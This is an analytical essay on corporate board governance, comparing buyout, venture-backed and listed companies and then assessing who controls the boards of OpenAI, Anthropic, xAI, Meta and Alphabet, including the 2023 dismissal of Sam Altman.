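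Venture capitalists have their own reasons to accept harm to others. Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture capitalists use their influence mainly to make founders take bigger risks. The usual theory is that they monitor founders to stop them from wasting money or enriching themselves.

The argument starts from venture funds' dependence on a few very large successes. A company that grows steadily into a decent business adds little to such a fund's returns. Founders see the choice between steady growth and trying for a very large success differently, because most of their wealth and working life is tied up in one company.

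In a simplified example, a start-up can choose a cautious plan that guarantees it will be worth $100 million, or a gamble with a 10% chance of making it worth $1.5 billion and a 90% chance of leaving it worthless. The gamble is worth $150 million on average. A founder with 30% of the shares would have to give up a guaranteed $30 million for a 10% chance of $450 million, and many would refuse. A fund with stakes in 20 such companies would want all of them to gamble, because it would then have an 88% chance of at least one success.

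Broughman and Wansley think that investors overcome the founders' reluctance with an unspoken bargain. Founders pursue the risky strategy, and in return the investors let them sell some shares early, keep their jobs when the company struggles and find a soft landing if it fails, such as a sale to a company that mainly wants to hire the staff. Preferred shares also push founders towards risk, since investors take most of the money from a mediocre sale and founders gain mainly from a very large one.

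On this view, founders kept control of more boards partly because investors offered them control in exchange for taking risks. Ewens and Malenko attribute the trend mainly to plentiful capital. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition between investors may be part of the reason, but they ask why founders would want less oversight if oversight makes their company more valuable. Founders also own shares, so they should welcome useful monitoring on the right terms.

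So far the bargain affects only people who agreed to it, and the gamble creates more value on average. The bargain becomes a problem when outsiders bear some of the risk. Suppose the gamble also does $80 million of harm to other people, whether or not it succeeds, while the cautious plan does none. The investors still prefer the gamble, even though it is now worth only $70 million to society on average, compared with $100 million for the cautious plan. Broughman and Wansley point to start-ups that defy regulators or run up billion-dollar losses to grow faster, and to scandals at Uber, WeWork and FTX that investors failed to prevent.

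Scandals are weak evidence about investors in general, because many venture-backed companies never have one. *Diversification, Risk, and Returns in Venture Capital*, by Buchner, Mohamed and Schwienbacher, provides more systematic evidence. Its results, from an international sample, are consistent with more diversified venture funds choosing riskier investments. But choosing a risky company is different from pressing a company to take more risk, and neither shows that outsiders were harmed.

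Concern for their reputation should restrain investors when harm is visible and people blame them for it. A venture firm needs to raise new funds every few years, and pension funds or universities may not want to be associated with a company that hurt people. Customers may also leave such a company, which makes it harder to sell or take public. However, the reputation that wins deals is mostly a reputation among founders. Broughman and Wansley argue that a reputation for being founder-friendly helps a venture firm get better terms, even though it leads to weaker monitoring later.

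The other reply is liability, but having to pay for the harm it does is a weak deterrent for a company that will probably fail. In the example, the company could easily pay $80 million if it succeeded, but nine times out of ten it would fail and have nothing left to pay with. The expected payment is therefore only $8 million, and the gamble is still worth $142 million to the shareholders, who can normally lose no more than they put in. Liability works much better against an established restaurant chain.

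Making the people who finance a company share its liability might help. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon studied a 1996 American law that reduced lenders' exposure to the cost of cleaning up polluted property pledged as collateral. Companies whose lenders became less exposed polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%. Lenders aren't shareholders and seldom sit on boards, but the result suggests that companies take more care when their financiers also stand to lose from the damage.

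## Do the effects depend on concentrated ownership?

Acharya and colleagues report that the 20 British interviewees disagreed about how much a board's effectiveness depends on who owns the company. Seven called the ownership structure critical, six called it important but not critical, and seven called it only somewhat helpful. So 13 didn't think a board needs a controlling owner to be effective. However, none of the 20 described a listed board that led on strategy, so the 13 were apparently predicting something they hadn't seen.

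The answers are also hard to interpret because a fund's ownership gives a board several advantages at once, and someone who calls ownership critical may have only one of them in mind. It helps to separate five conditions:

1. An owner has enough votes to replace the board.
2. The owner's stake is large enough to pay for monitoring.
3. The owner's own people sit in the boardroom, with staff to support them.
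4. The owner plans to sell the company, which sets a deadline.
5. Everyone on the board agrees on one measure of success.

Only the votes and the stake make ownership concentrated. The other three features usually come with a buyout, but a company without a large shareholder could in principle give its directors staff, set itself a deadline or agree on a measure.

### After the owner sells

One way to test whether ownership matters is to follow companies that lose a controlling owner. When a fund lists a company on the stock exchange, other investors buy shares and ownership begins to spread. Robert Gertner and Steven Kaplan studied the boards of such companies in *The Value-Maximizing Board* (1996). They reasoned that these companies were more likely than ordinary listed ones to choose the board that maximizes their value. They found that these companies had smaller boards than otherwise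 similar ones. *Does Private Equity Create Wealth?* (Masulis and Thomas, 2009) cites this paper as evidence that improvements in operating performance last for at least several years after the listing.

On this evidence, a company can keep the benefits of a buyout after the owner leaves. But a fund sometimes keeps a stake after the listing, so it may still have votes and directors at the company a few years later. Some improvements, such as closing a loss-making factory, would also last under any board.

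*Reverse LBO Decision and Firm Performance* gives a less favourable account. It studies 62 companies that returned to the stock market between 1983 and 1987 after a buyout, and finds that they performed very well before the listing and disappointingly afterwards. It attributes this partly to sellers knowing more than buyers, which lets them list a company when its results are unusually good. Investors seem to have expected the weaker results.

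Both findings could be true. Suppose a company's profit margin is 8% before the buyout, 14% in the year before the listing and 11% three years later. Investors who hoped for 14% would be disappointed, although the company is still more profitable than before the fund bought it. The decline would be better evidence of when the fund chose to sell than of what happens to a board without a controlling owner.

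Venture-backed companies also lose their concentrated ownership when they list. Hochberg (2011), in *Venture Capital and Corporate Governance in the Newly Public Firm*, compared similar newly listed companies with and without venture backing. Venture capitalists may choose companies that are already well run, so Hochberg used differences in the supply of venture capital as an instrument. When more capital is available, a company of the same quality is more likely to get funding.

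The venture-backed companies manipulated their reported earnings less and had more independent boards. Their share prices also reacted better when they adopted shareholder rights agreements, which make a hostile takeover more expensive. Managers can use these agreements to protect their own jobs, so the better reaction suggests that shareholders trusted these boards to prevent that.

Hochberg didn't find the same effects for every kind of large shareholder, so it seems that improving a company's governance takes more than a large stake and also depends on what the shareholder does with it. But the study covers companies around the time of listing, when the venture capitalists had only just stopped being private owners. It shows that a listed company can inherit good governance, but not how long that governance lasts.

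Other research on newly listed companies is divided. Cumming, Hass and colleagues (2022), in *Does Venture Capital Backing Improve Disclosure Controls and Procedures?*, found that venture-backed companies had stronger controls over what they disclose. But *Looking Attractive until You Sell*, which studied 160 newly listed companies, found more manipulation of earnings in those backed by venture capitalists. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for about 180 days after a listing, and a venture capitalist who plans to sell as soon as that period ends has an obvious reason to welcome flattering accounts. The effect seems to have been weaker when the investors had a strong reputation, perhaps because they expected to list other companies later. Hochberg's use of an instrumental variable makes the favourable result somewhat more convincing, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume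 that an engaged investor always wants honest figures.

Investors' knowledge of a company can remain useful after they lose control of it. *Venturing Beyond the IPO* (Iliev and Lowry, 2019) finds that about 15% of venture-backed companies raise more money from venture capitalists within five years of listing. These investments increased value for both the companies and the investors. Iliev and Lowry think this is because venture capitalists know enough to back worthwhile projects that other investors can't easily judge.

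### How many votes, and how large a stake?

Even in a buyout, the fund doesn't have to own nearly all of the company. Masulis and Thomas cite a study of 64 American buyouts in which the private-equity firm bought a median of 51.6% of the ordinary shares. Managers held 20% and other investors the rest. In the earlier example, where monitoring costs $5 million and adds $100 million to the company's value, an owner with 51.6% would still gain $46.6 million after paying for the monitoring. It could also replace the board without anyone else's agreement.

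These votes let a fund act quickly. In the 66 British buyouts that Acharya and colleagues examined, 39% of chief executives and 33% of finance directors had lost their positions by the end of the first 100 days, some before the purchase was complete. A shareholder with 5% of a listed company would have to persuade other shareholders first.

The legal reforms in eastern Europe are the best evidence on whether an owner needs a majority, because companies with minority funds improved once their boards could dismiss a chief executive without a shareholder vote. The fund still had to convince other directors, but they had met the chief executive too. Someone must have the power to replace the chief executive, but it doesn't have to be a single majority owner. An investor without that power may achieve little, as with the funds that paid for oil and gas wells but had no say over the companies'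 managers.

Activist investors have an even smaller share of the votes. An activist, usually a hedge fund, buys a few per cent of a listed company and campaigns for changes such as selling a division or replacing the chief executive. Many also ask for board seats. Gow, Shin and Srinivasan (2014), in *Activist Directors*, examined nearly 2,000 campaigns from 2004 to 2012 and identified 824 directors whom companies appointed in response to activists' demands.

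After the campaigns, the companies' return on assets rose by about two percentage points. They sold more divisions, made fewer acquisitions and replaced more chief executives. Most of these changes were larger when the activist got a board seat. Activists with seats also held their shares for longer, which doesn't fit the idea that they only want a quick rise in the share price.

These results suggest, but don't establish, that a small stake can be enough for an engaged director to change a listed company. Activists choose companies they expect to improve, and the activists who win seats may be those with the strongest case. The effect of the seat is also hard to separate from the effect of the campaign, because a chief executive who has just accepted an activist's nominee may already have agreed to other demands, such as selling a division.

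Activists also rely partly on concentrated ownership. A few per cent of a very large company can be worth enough to pay for monitoring, as Trian's stake in DuPont showed. An activist can also appeal to the other large shareholders, and the threat of losing a vote often makes a company negotiate. This works only if a fairly small number of investors hold enough shares to decide the outcome and are willing to listen. If founders held most of the votes, the company could ignore an activist even if the activist was right.

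Companies could also give the directors themselves a stake. In a 2000 study of listed companies, Tod Perry found that boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance if the outside directors received incentive pay. The pay may not be the cause, since directors who want to be independent of management may prefer to be paid that way. Acharya and colleagues suggest giving outside directors shares that depend on the company's total return to shareholders over a rolling three-year period.

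A director would need a surprisingly small stake if someone else paid for the monitoring. The earlier condition, $\alpha G>c$, assumes that the person who monitors pays the whole cost. Let the company pay a fraction $s$ of it instead, by hiring analysts and paying directors for their time. All shareholders then share that part of the cost, and monitoring is worthwhile for a director with a fraction $\alpha$ of the shares when

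$$\alpha\,(G-sc)>(1-s)\,c.$$

With the same figures as before, suppose the company pays $4.95 million of the $5 million and the director bears the other $50,000 in effort and lost opportunities. The stake the director needs falls from 5% to about 0.05%. That is still five times what non-executives of FTSE 100 companies held on average, but a medium-sized company could easily give that much to a few directors.

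The calculation assumes the company spends the $4.95 million well. A fund that wastes money on monitoring loses mostly its own profit, but directors who spend the company's money on a large staff lose almost nothing if the staff turn out to be useless. Without a large owner, someone else has to check that the work is worth its cost.

### Can directors be well informed without a large owner behind them?

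The British management buyouts had concentrated ownership but no fund. Cornelli and Karakaş found that, after allowing for company size, boards shrank about as much in these buyouts as in those with a fund. But in the management buyouts nobody replaced the outside directors, because the managers now owned the company and had no reason to supervise themselves. Concentrated ownership alone therefore seems to make boards smaller, but the outsiders who monitor come from the fund.

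*Inside SMBOs' Boards* (Zhou, 2015) links those outsiders to performance in British secondary management buyouts, in which the owners of a company that has already had one buyout sell it in another. Only some of these deals had a fund behind them. Companies with more fund-related directors tended to have better profitability, productivity, and growth in sales and employment afterwards. This may be because funds put more people on the boards of promising companies, although the earlier British data suggest that they send more people to difficult ones. Companies that appointed skilled inside directors also tended to perform better, so directors' ability may matter as much as their connection to the owner.

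Independent directors with hardly any shares can also be useful, as long as they can find out what is going on. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) showed this by using a change in American rules as an experiment. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, new rules in the early 2000s forced many listed companies to add outside directors, while companies that already met the rules didn't have to change. Board changes therefore depended more on the rules than on companies' recent results.

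Duchin and colleagues estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company. They looked at how many stock analysts followed it, how much the analysts' forecasts differed and how wrong the forecasts turned out to be. When companies added outside directors, performance improved if information was easy to get and got worse if it was hard to get.

The ownership of these companies hadn't changed, so the improvement in the first group is good evidence that outside directors can help without a controlling owner. The decline in the second group matters just as much, because it shows that a director who doesn't understand the business can do harm, for example by taking up the chief executive's time or blocking good projects. But analysts' forecasts measure what someone outside the company can learn. A director who spends weeks with the staff might understand a company that analysts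 don't, and the study didn't test whether more time would have turned the harm into a benefit.

Companies seem to consider how hard it is for outsiders to learn about the business when they choose directors. Lehn, Patro and Zhao (2008), in *Determinants of the Size and Structure of Corporate Boards*, followed 82 American companies that survived from 1935 to 2000. Large companies had bigger boards with more outsiders, while companies with more opportunities to grow had smaller boards with more insiders. Lehn and colleagues argue that outsiders struggle to learn about fast-growing companies, partly because the best source is the chief executive, who is busy and may prefer to hide some things.

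In 2007 the biotechnology company Genentech had only seven directors, although its market value was well above that of the manufacturer Honeywell, which had 12. Four of Genentech's directors had PhDs and another was a medical doctor. A company that is hard for outsiders to understand can therefore choose directors who already know the science, instead of relying on long visits to teach them.

Lehn and colleagues found no reliable link between a company's performance and either the size of its board or the board's share of insiders, once they allowed for the reasons companies have different boards. One explanation is that most of these companies already had a board that suited them. This is likely because the sample leaves out every company that failed or disappeared in a merger over 65 years. At the least, the finding is a reason not to expect much from simply making a board smaller or more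 independent.

Directors' attention also matters, even when they own very little. In *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?* (2019), Masulis and Zhang studied independent directors who were suddenly distracted by a serious problem elsewhere, such as an illness or trouble at their main employer. About a fifth of independent directors were distracted in this way in a typical year, and they attended fewer board meetings and were more likely to resign.

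Companies with more distracted directors lost value and had worse operating results. Their acquisitions were less profitable and their accounts were less reliable. The harm was greater when the distracted directors had important monitoring jobs. The distraction usually came from outside the company, so the company's own problems are unlikely to have caused it. The ordinary work of independent directors therefore appears to benefit companies.

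Raising a listed director's time from 19 days a year to 54 might help much less than cutting it from 19 to five would hurt. A director who stops reading the board papers may miss a bad acquisition that 19 days a year would have been enough to catch. Masulis and Zhang studied directors whose attention fell below its normal level, and no comparable study has followed independent directors who suddenly had far more time.

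The normal level may be too low for the largest companies. *Board 3.0* (2019), by the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, uses the bank JPMorgan Chase as an example. The bank and its predecessors had 9,662 employees in 16 countries in 1976, and it had 252,539 in 60 countries by 2017. Over roughly the same period, its board shrank from 24 directors to about 12, and by the end all of them except the chief executive were independent. The number of employees per director therefore rose from about 400 to about 21,000.

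Gilson and Gordon propose that listed companies add a few directors with much more time, a staff of analysts and better pay to test management's strategy. The law firm Debevoise (2019) explains that these directors would join the existing ones rather than replace them, with the private-equity board as the model. In effect, Gilson and Gordon predict that informed directors with enough resources can do much of what a fund's partners do, without a controlling owner. No listed company seems to have tried the full design, so the prediction is untested. Gilson and Gordon themselves give a reason to doubt it. In a passage quoted in Institutional Investor's *Want a Better Board?*, they attribute the engagement of buyout boards to "the high-powered incentives of the PE sponsor", which a listed company doesn't have. Gilson had also written in 2008, with Charles Whitehead, that part-time independent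 directors, however good, are "not the equivalent of full-time, highly incentivized private equity managers".

Listed companies have copied buyouts before, but only in part. Before 1980, their executives owned little of the company and their boards weren't very active. Kaplan argued in Chicago Booth's *The Evolution of U.S. Corporate Governance* that their shareholders, boards and managers had adopted the lessons of the 1980s. Giving executives more shares turned out to be fairly easy. The directors' time seems to have been harder to copy, since the British interviews found a gap of 35 days a year long after the buyouts of the 1980s. Finding ten experienced people with 54 free days a year is harder than changing a pay policy.

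### A deadline and one measure of success

Funds want to sell soon because delay reduces their annual return. A fund that doubles its money in three years earns about 26% a year, and one that takes six years earns about 12%. According to Acharya and colleagues, the pressure to sell gives buyout boards a sense of urgency. One interviewee found it easier to make sound decisions with a goal several years away than with quarterly earnings targets. This pressure therefore makes a buyout board less patient than a family owner might be, but still allows it more patience than a listed company's board worried about its next results.

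Other concentrated owners don't have the same deadline. By August 2007, 60 of the 88 fund-backed companies that Cornelli and Karakaş followed had been sold, had listed or had gone bankrupt, compared with five of the 42 pure management buyouts. The gap is partly due to timing, because most of the deals from 1998 and 1999, which had more time to reach an exit, were fund-backed. But it is wide enough to suggest that managers who own their company are often content to keep it. It would be hard to isolate the deadline's effect by comparing the two groups' performance, because the management buyouts also had no fund on the board, were much smaller and probably had different goals.

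Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. Masulis and Thomas argue that a planned sale gives a fund reason to make lasting improvements, because the buyer will pay less for gains that look temporary. This works only if the buyer can tell lasting gains from temporary ones, just as a planned sale discourages neglect of safety precautions only if the buyer can detect it. Some companies performed well before a listing and disappointed afterwards, which suggests that buyers can't always tell the difference, or that sellers can list when results are about to fall.

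Activist investors offer some evidence that directors can be effective without a fixed date for a sale. These investors can sell when they like, and those with board seats stay invested longer. However, most intend to sell eventually, so this shows only that the date can be flexible.

It is even harder to tell how much the effects depend on having a single measure of success. Buyout boards have an obvious one, the value of the shares when the fund sells. For listed boards, the interviewees named governance most often as a priority, and value creation came fourth, behind strategy and succession. A single measure makes disagreements easier to settle. If two directors disagree about closing a factory, they can agree that the answer depends on how closing it would affect the sale price. A board that also cares about jobs, the environment and national security can agree on all the facts and still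 have no way to decide.

Even investors can disagree about the measure. When several funds buy a company together, they hold more of its board seats in total, according to Cornelli and Karakaş, presumably because each wants its own representative. A venture board has a similar problem when founders and investors want to sell at different times. Shareholders of a listed company disagree still more, and hedge funds that have bet on a fall in the share price want the company to do badly.

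None of the studies of listed companies shows what happens when directors lack a clear measure of success. Duchin and colleagues, Masulis and Zhang, and Gow and colleagues all judged boards mostly by profits, share prices and other financial results. The companies they studied all had a share price, which gave directors a common standard even if they also cared about other things. A better test would be to study engaged boards of hospitals or charities, where directors could work as hard as a fund's partners but would have to argue about what counts as success.

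Having one measure may also make an engaged board more dangerous. Debevoise thinks directors of listed companies are probably more averse to risk than their investors would like. But if a project could seriously hurt people outside the company, a cautious director with several goals may be more useful than a knowledgeable one who cares only about the sale price. The buyouts of nursing homes and colleges are the clearest examples of how badly customers can fare when a company pursues a financial measure and others pay the bill.

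### Which of the five can a board do without?

The power to replace the chief executive looks necessary. Without it, directors who discovered a serious problem could only try to persuade someone else to act, and the east European companies improved when their boards could act themselves. A majority owner doesn't look necessary, since minority funds and activists have both changed companies with far fewer votes, though they needed support from other directors or shareholders.

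Directors need a way to understand the company as well as power over it. Adding outside directors made performance worse at companies that were hard to learn about. Putting the owner's employees on the board is a proven way to provide that understanding, and probably the most convenient one, because the fund has already studied the business and has staff who can keep studying it. Independent directors can provide it at simpler companies. Trying Gilson and Gordon's proposal would show whether they could also provide it at a complicated company if they had enough time and staff.

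A large stake helps mainly because it pays for the work and gives someone a reason to make sure it is done well. Large stakes don't guarantee this, as FTX's investors showed. The company could pay for the work instead, but no study has yet shown that directors with almost no shares will keep asking awkward questions for years when no large shareholder would notice if they stopped.

Researchers have not tested the deadline and the single measure separately. Nearly every engaged board they have studied had both, or at least had investors who planned to sell and cared most about the price. Some listed boards function reasonably well without a buyout's deadline or its agreement on goals, but this doesn't show that an engaged board could do the same, because those listed boards spend far less time on the company and their members rarely try to lead its strategy.

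## Which of these conditions do frontier AI developers meet?

None of the leading American AI developers has an owner like a buyout fund. Such a fund has a large stake, can replace the board, appoints its own people as directors, plans to sell the company and judges results by the sale price. At Meta, and at SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the chief executive is also the controlling owner. A foundation chooses OpenAI's directors and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's, while the large investors in both have little say. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is closest to a buyout, because its founders control the votes but employ someone else to run it.

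| | Who can replace the directors | Who has a large stake | Owner's people on the board | Planned sale | One measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its foundation | The foundation, Microsoft, other investors, staff | The foundation's directors, but nobody from Microsoft | No, but it has filed to list its shares | No |
| Anthropic | A trust (four of seven seats) and the co-founders (the rest) | Amazon, Google, the co-founders | Two co-founders | No, listed in November 2026 | No |
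| xAI, within SpaceX | Musk | Musk | Musk himself | No, listed in June 2026 | Share value, as Musk judges it |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg himself | No, already listed | Share value, as Zuckerberg judges it |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Page and Brin | Both founders | No, already listed | Mostly share value |

The ownership and board details for OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet are from 2025. OpenAI's are the most likely to be out of date, because it has raised a lot of money since then.

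### Founders who control the votes

In 2025 Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes but about 13% of its shares, because his special shares carry ten votes each. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, whose stock-market listing concentrated power with him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Both men have plenty of reason to care how well their companies perform, but each can replace the directors who would monitor him. An engaged board could still tell Zuckerberg things he didn't know and argue with him, and he might listen, but it would struggle to stop him if he didn't.

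Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, The Straits Times reports. If Zuckerberg still owned 13% of Meta, about $2.3 billion of that would effectively come from him. The settlement shows that a controlling owner can have a great deal to lose and still resist shareholders' warnings about a harm, though it doesn't prove that the activists' proposals would have worked.

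Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in 2019, and Sundar Pichai now runs the company. In 2025 they both still sat on the board and together held slightly more than half the shareholder votes. They could therefore dismiss Pichai, and their shares would gain value if his replacement did better. Two of Google's earliest investors, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, were also directors. However, nobody plans to sell Alphabet, and Brin has gone back to working on its AI models, so he would partly be overseeing his own work.

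AI is also only one of several businesses at all three companies. An Alphabet director who spent 54 days a year on the job, as buyout directors reportedly do, would have to divide that time among search, advertising, cloud computing, self-driving cars and AI.

### A trust with votes and no shares in the profit

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering to date, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profit.

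The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so the co-founders choose every director the trust doesn't.

Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

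NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. In October, its directors might not have had enough votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), lists three directors chosen by the trust, two co-founders, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May. If its three directors had voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three had opposed them, the vote would have been tied.

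Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which he presumably would have in a vote on his own job. A tied motion normally fails, so the trust's directors would have needed Razavi or a co-founder to vote with them. The trust could have avoided this problem by filling its empty seat.

The trust may also have less power than its number of seats suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the co-founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can act against management only as long as the co-founders and employees don't unite against it, and they are the people most likely to object to Amodei's dismissal. According to loops, the agreement that governs the trust wasn't public in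 early October, so outsiders couldn't check the exact conditions.

The co-founders' share gives Amodei less power than Musk or Zuckerberg. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use it, so he needs the support of three of the other six. If no majority agrees, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes follow the split among the public shareholders. The share disappears if the number of remaining co-founders stays below three for 90 days. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need longer to replace them.

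Still, the co-founders are a close group of executives who have worked together for years. If they also chose most of the board, Anthropic would resemble the British management buyouts, where no outsiders supervised the managers. Anthropic differs from those buyouts because the trust has four board seats.

The co-founders also have a large financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 243 million ordinary shares for each of them at the end of September, including some options. Their combined 1.7 billion shares are worth $141 billion at the offering price of $83, or roughly 13% of the company. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they would then own less than 3% of the company, or about $4 billion each, and still have 50.1% of the votes. Giving away the shares would make their personal wealth less dependent on the share price, but $4 billion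 is still a significant incentive.

### How well can Anthropic's directors know the company?

The Standard reports that in October the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience with products that can kill people and that regulators test before companies can sell them. But running Novartis probably leaves him far fewer than 54 days a year for Anthropic.

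Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chairs the board. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors, which stock-exchange rules allow because the trust controls the board. If the directors met to discuss replacing him, she would normally chair the meeting. The trust's directors could still outvote her, but her position may make it harder for them to hear doubts about him from people who work for them both.

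Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That could be a weakness, because Anthropic is hard for outsiders to understand. Genentech put scientists on its board, whereas most of Anthropic's outside directors come from running large organisations. Anthropic's trustees now include a physicist, but they don't sit on the board.

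Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They could do something like the job of a fund's analysts if they reported to the directors as well as to management. Otherwise, the directors would still depend on what executives chose to pass on.

### OpenAI's foundation has money at stake

Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the right to appoint and remove all the directors of the business. At the time of the reorganisation, the Foundation held about 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and staff the rest.

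These stakes have probably shrunk. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was then worth $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). If that value includes the new money, the new investors got about 14% of the company. The foundation's share would then have fallen to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion, assuming it bought no new shares and OpenAI issued no others.

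Unlike Anthropic's trust, then, OpenAI's foundation easily passes the earlier test of whether monitoring is worthwhile. But while a buyout fund's partners share in its profit, any gain in the foundation's stake goes to charity. That may leave the foundation's directors freer to turn down a profitable but dangerous project, though it also gives them less personal incentive to spend time on oversight.

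In October 2025 nearly all the foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the business. The foundation's power to remove the business's directors was therefore largely held by those same directors. An exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sat only on the foundation's board and chaired its safety and security committee. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced that month, this committee can halt the release of a model. The terms also require the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

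On those questions, OpenAI's board has a single goal, at least on paper. But two directors could agree that only the mission matters and still disagree about whether releasing a model would serve it, and they would have no figure like a sale price to show later who was right. Anthropic's directors have an even broader task because the company is a public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI.

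OpenAI's newest directors have financial expertise. In July 2026 the company appointed David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Vince chairs the audit committee. These are sensible choices for a company that may soon have to publish its accounts, but both men have other full-time jobs and neither adds much technical knowledge of AI.

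### Investors with money and few votes

Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the offering price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 1% increase in its value would be worth about $1.6 billion to Amazon, enough to pay for a lot of monitoring. But both companies hold non-voting shares, and neither had a representative on the board in October.

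Some venture and growth investors also have large stakes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, drawing on press reports, puts ICONIQ Capital's stake at about $17 billion, Menlo Ventures' at about $14 billion and Spark Capital's at about $7 billion. Razavi is a partner at Spark. A 1% rise in the company's value would add about $70 million to the smallest of these stakes. Before the listing, investors like these could choose one director, but now the co-founders decide whether an investor gets a board seat.

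Venture investors can usually influence a company when it needs more money, but Anthropic doesn't need any soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and share sales brought in about $105 billion more. Its commitments due within a year were $69.8 billion. It has promised to spend about $895 billion in the longer run, nearly all of it on computing. If revenue fell short, it might have to raise more money from investors, who could then demand votes or board seats.

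They may not want to wait that long. Holders of more than 0.5% of the shares can't sell freely for up to a year, and most other existing holders face the same limit for up to 180 days. After that, an investor who dislikes what the company is doing can sell its shares. A venture fund has to sell eventually, but its deadline puts little pressure on a board it doesn't control.

Investors have accepted similar terms elsewhere. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping voting control,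 so the difference may come from which companies use the structure and doesn't show that weak shareholders make companies better.

Microsoft's position at OpenAI is similar. It had no seat on the board in 2025, despite owning more than a quarter of the company. Eadicicco and Duffy report that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but hadn't decided when to list. A listing would let investors sell their shares more easily, but wouldn't by itself give them any say over the directors.

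### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI provided an unusually clear test of a board with legal power but no large owner backing it. A charity then controlled OpenAI's business, and the charity's board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with the board but giving few details.

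Investors had no vote on the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of it just before the announcement. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

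Many people concluded that the board had never really been in charge. It could choose who held the title of chief executive, but Microsoft supplied the money and computing power, and the company was worth little without its researchers. The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale. In a buyout, the owner who dismisses the chief executive also controls the capital, so the chief executive can't appeal to another backer.

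Others blame how the directors went about it. They had no permanent successor ready and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. They hadn't prepared Microsoft or the staff, and they never gave a public explanation detailed enough to win people over. On this view, a board with the same powers could have succeeded if it had collected its evidence, found a credible replacement and explained itself.

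The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety hadn't caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority and hadn't expected the decision to destabilise the company, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

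Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different account in a 2024 podcast interview. She said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the directors lacked the regular contact with the company that keeps a buyout director informed. Asking the staff for evidence might also have warned Altman before the board was ready to act.

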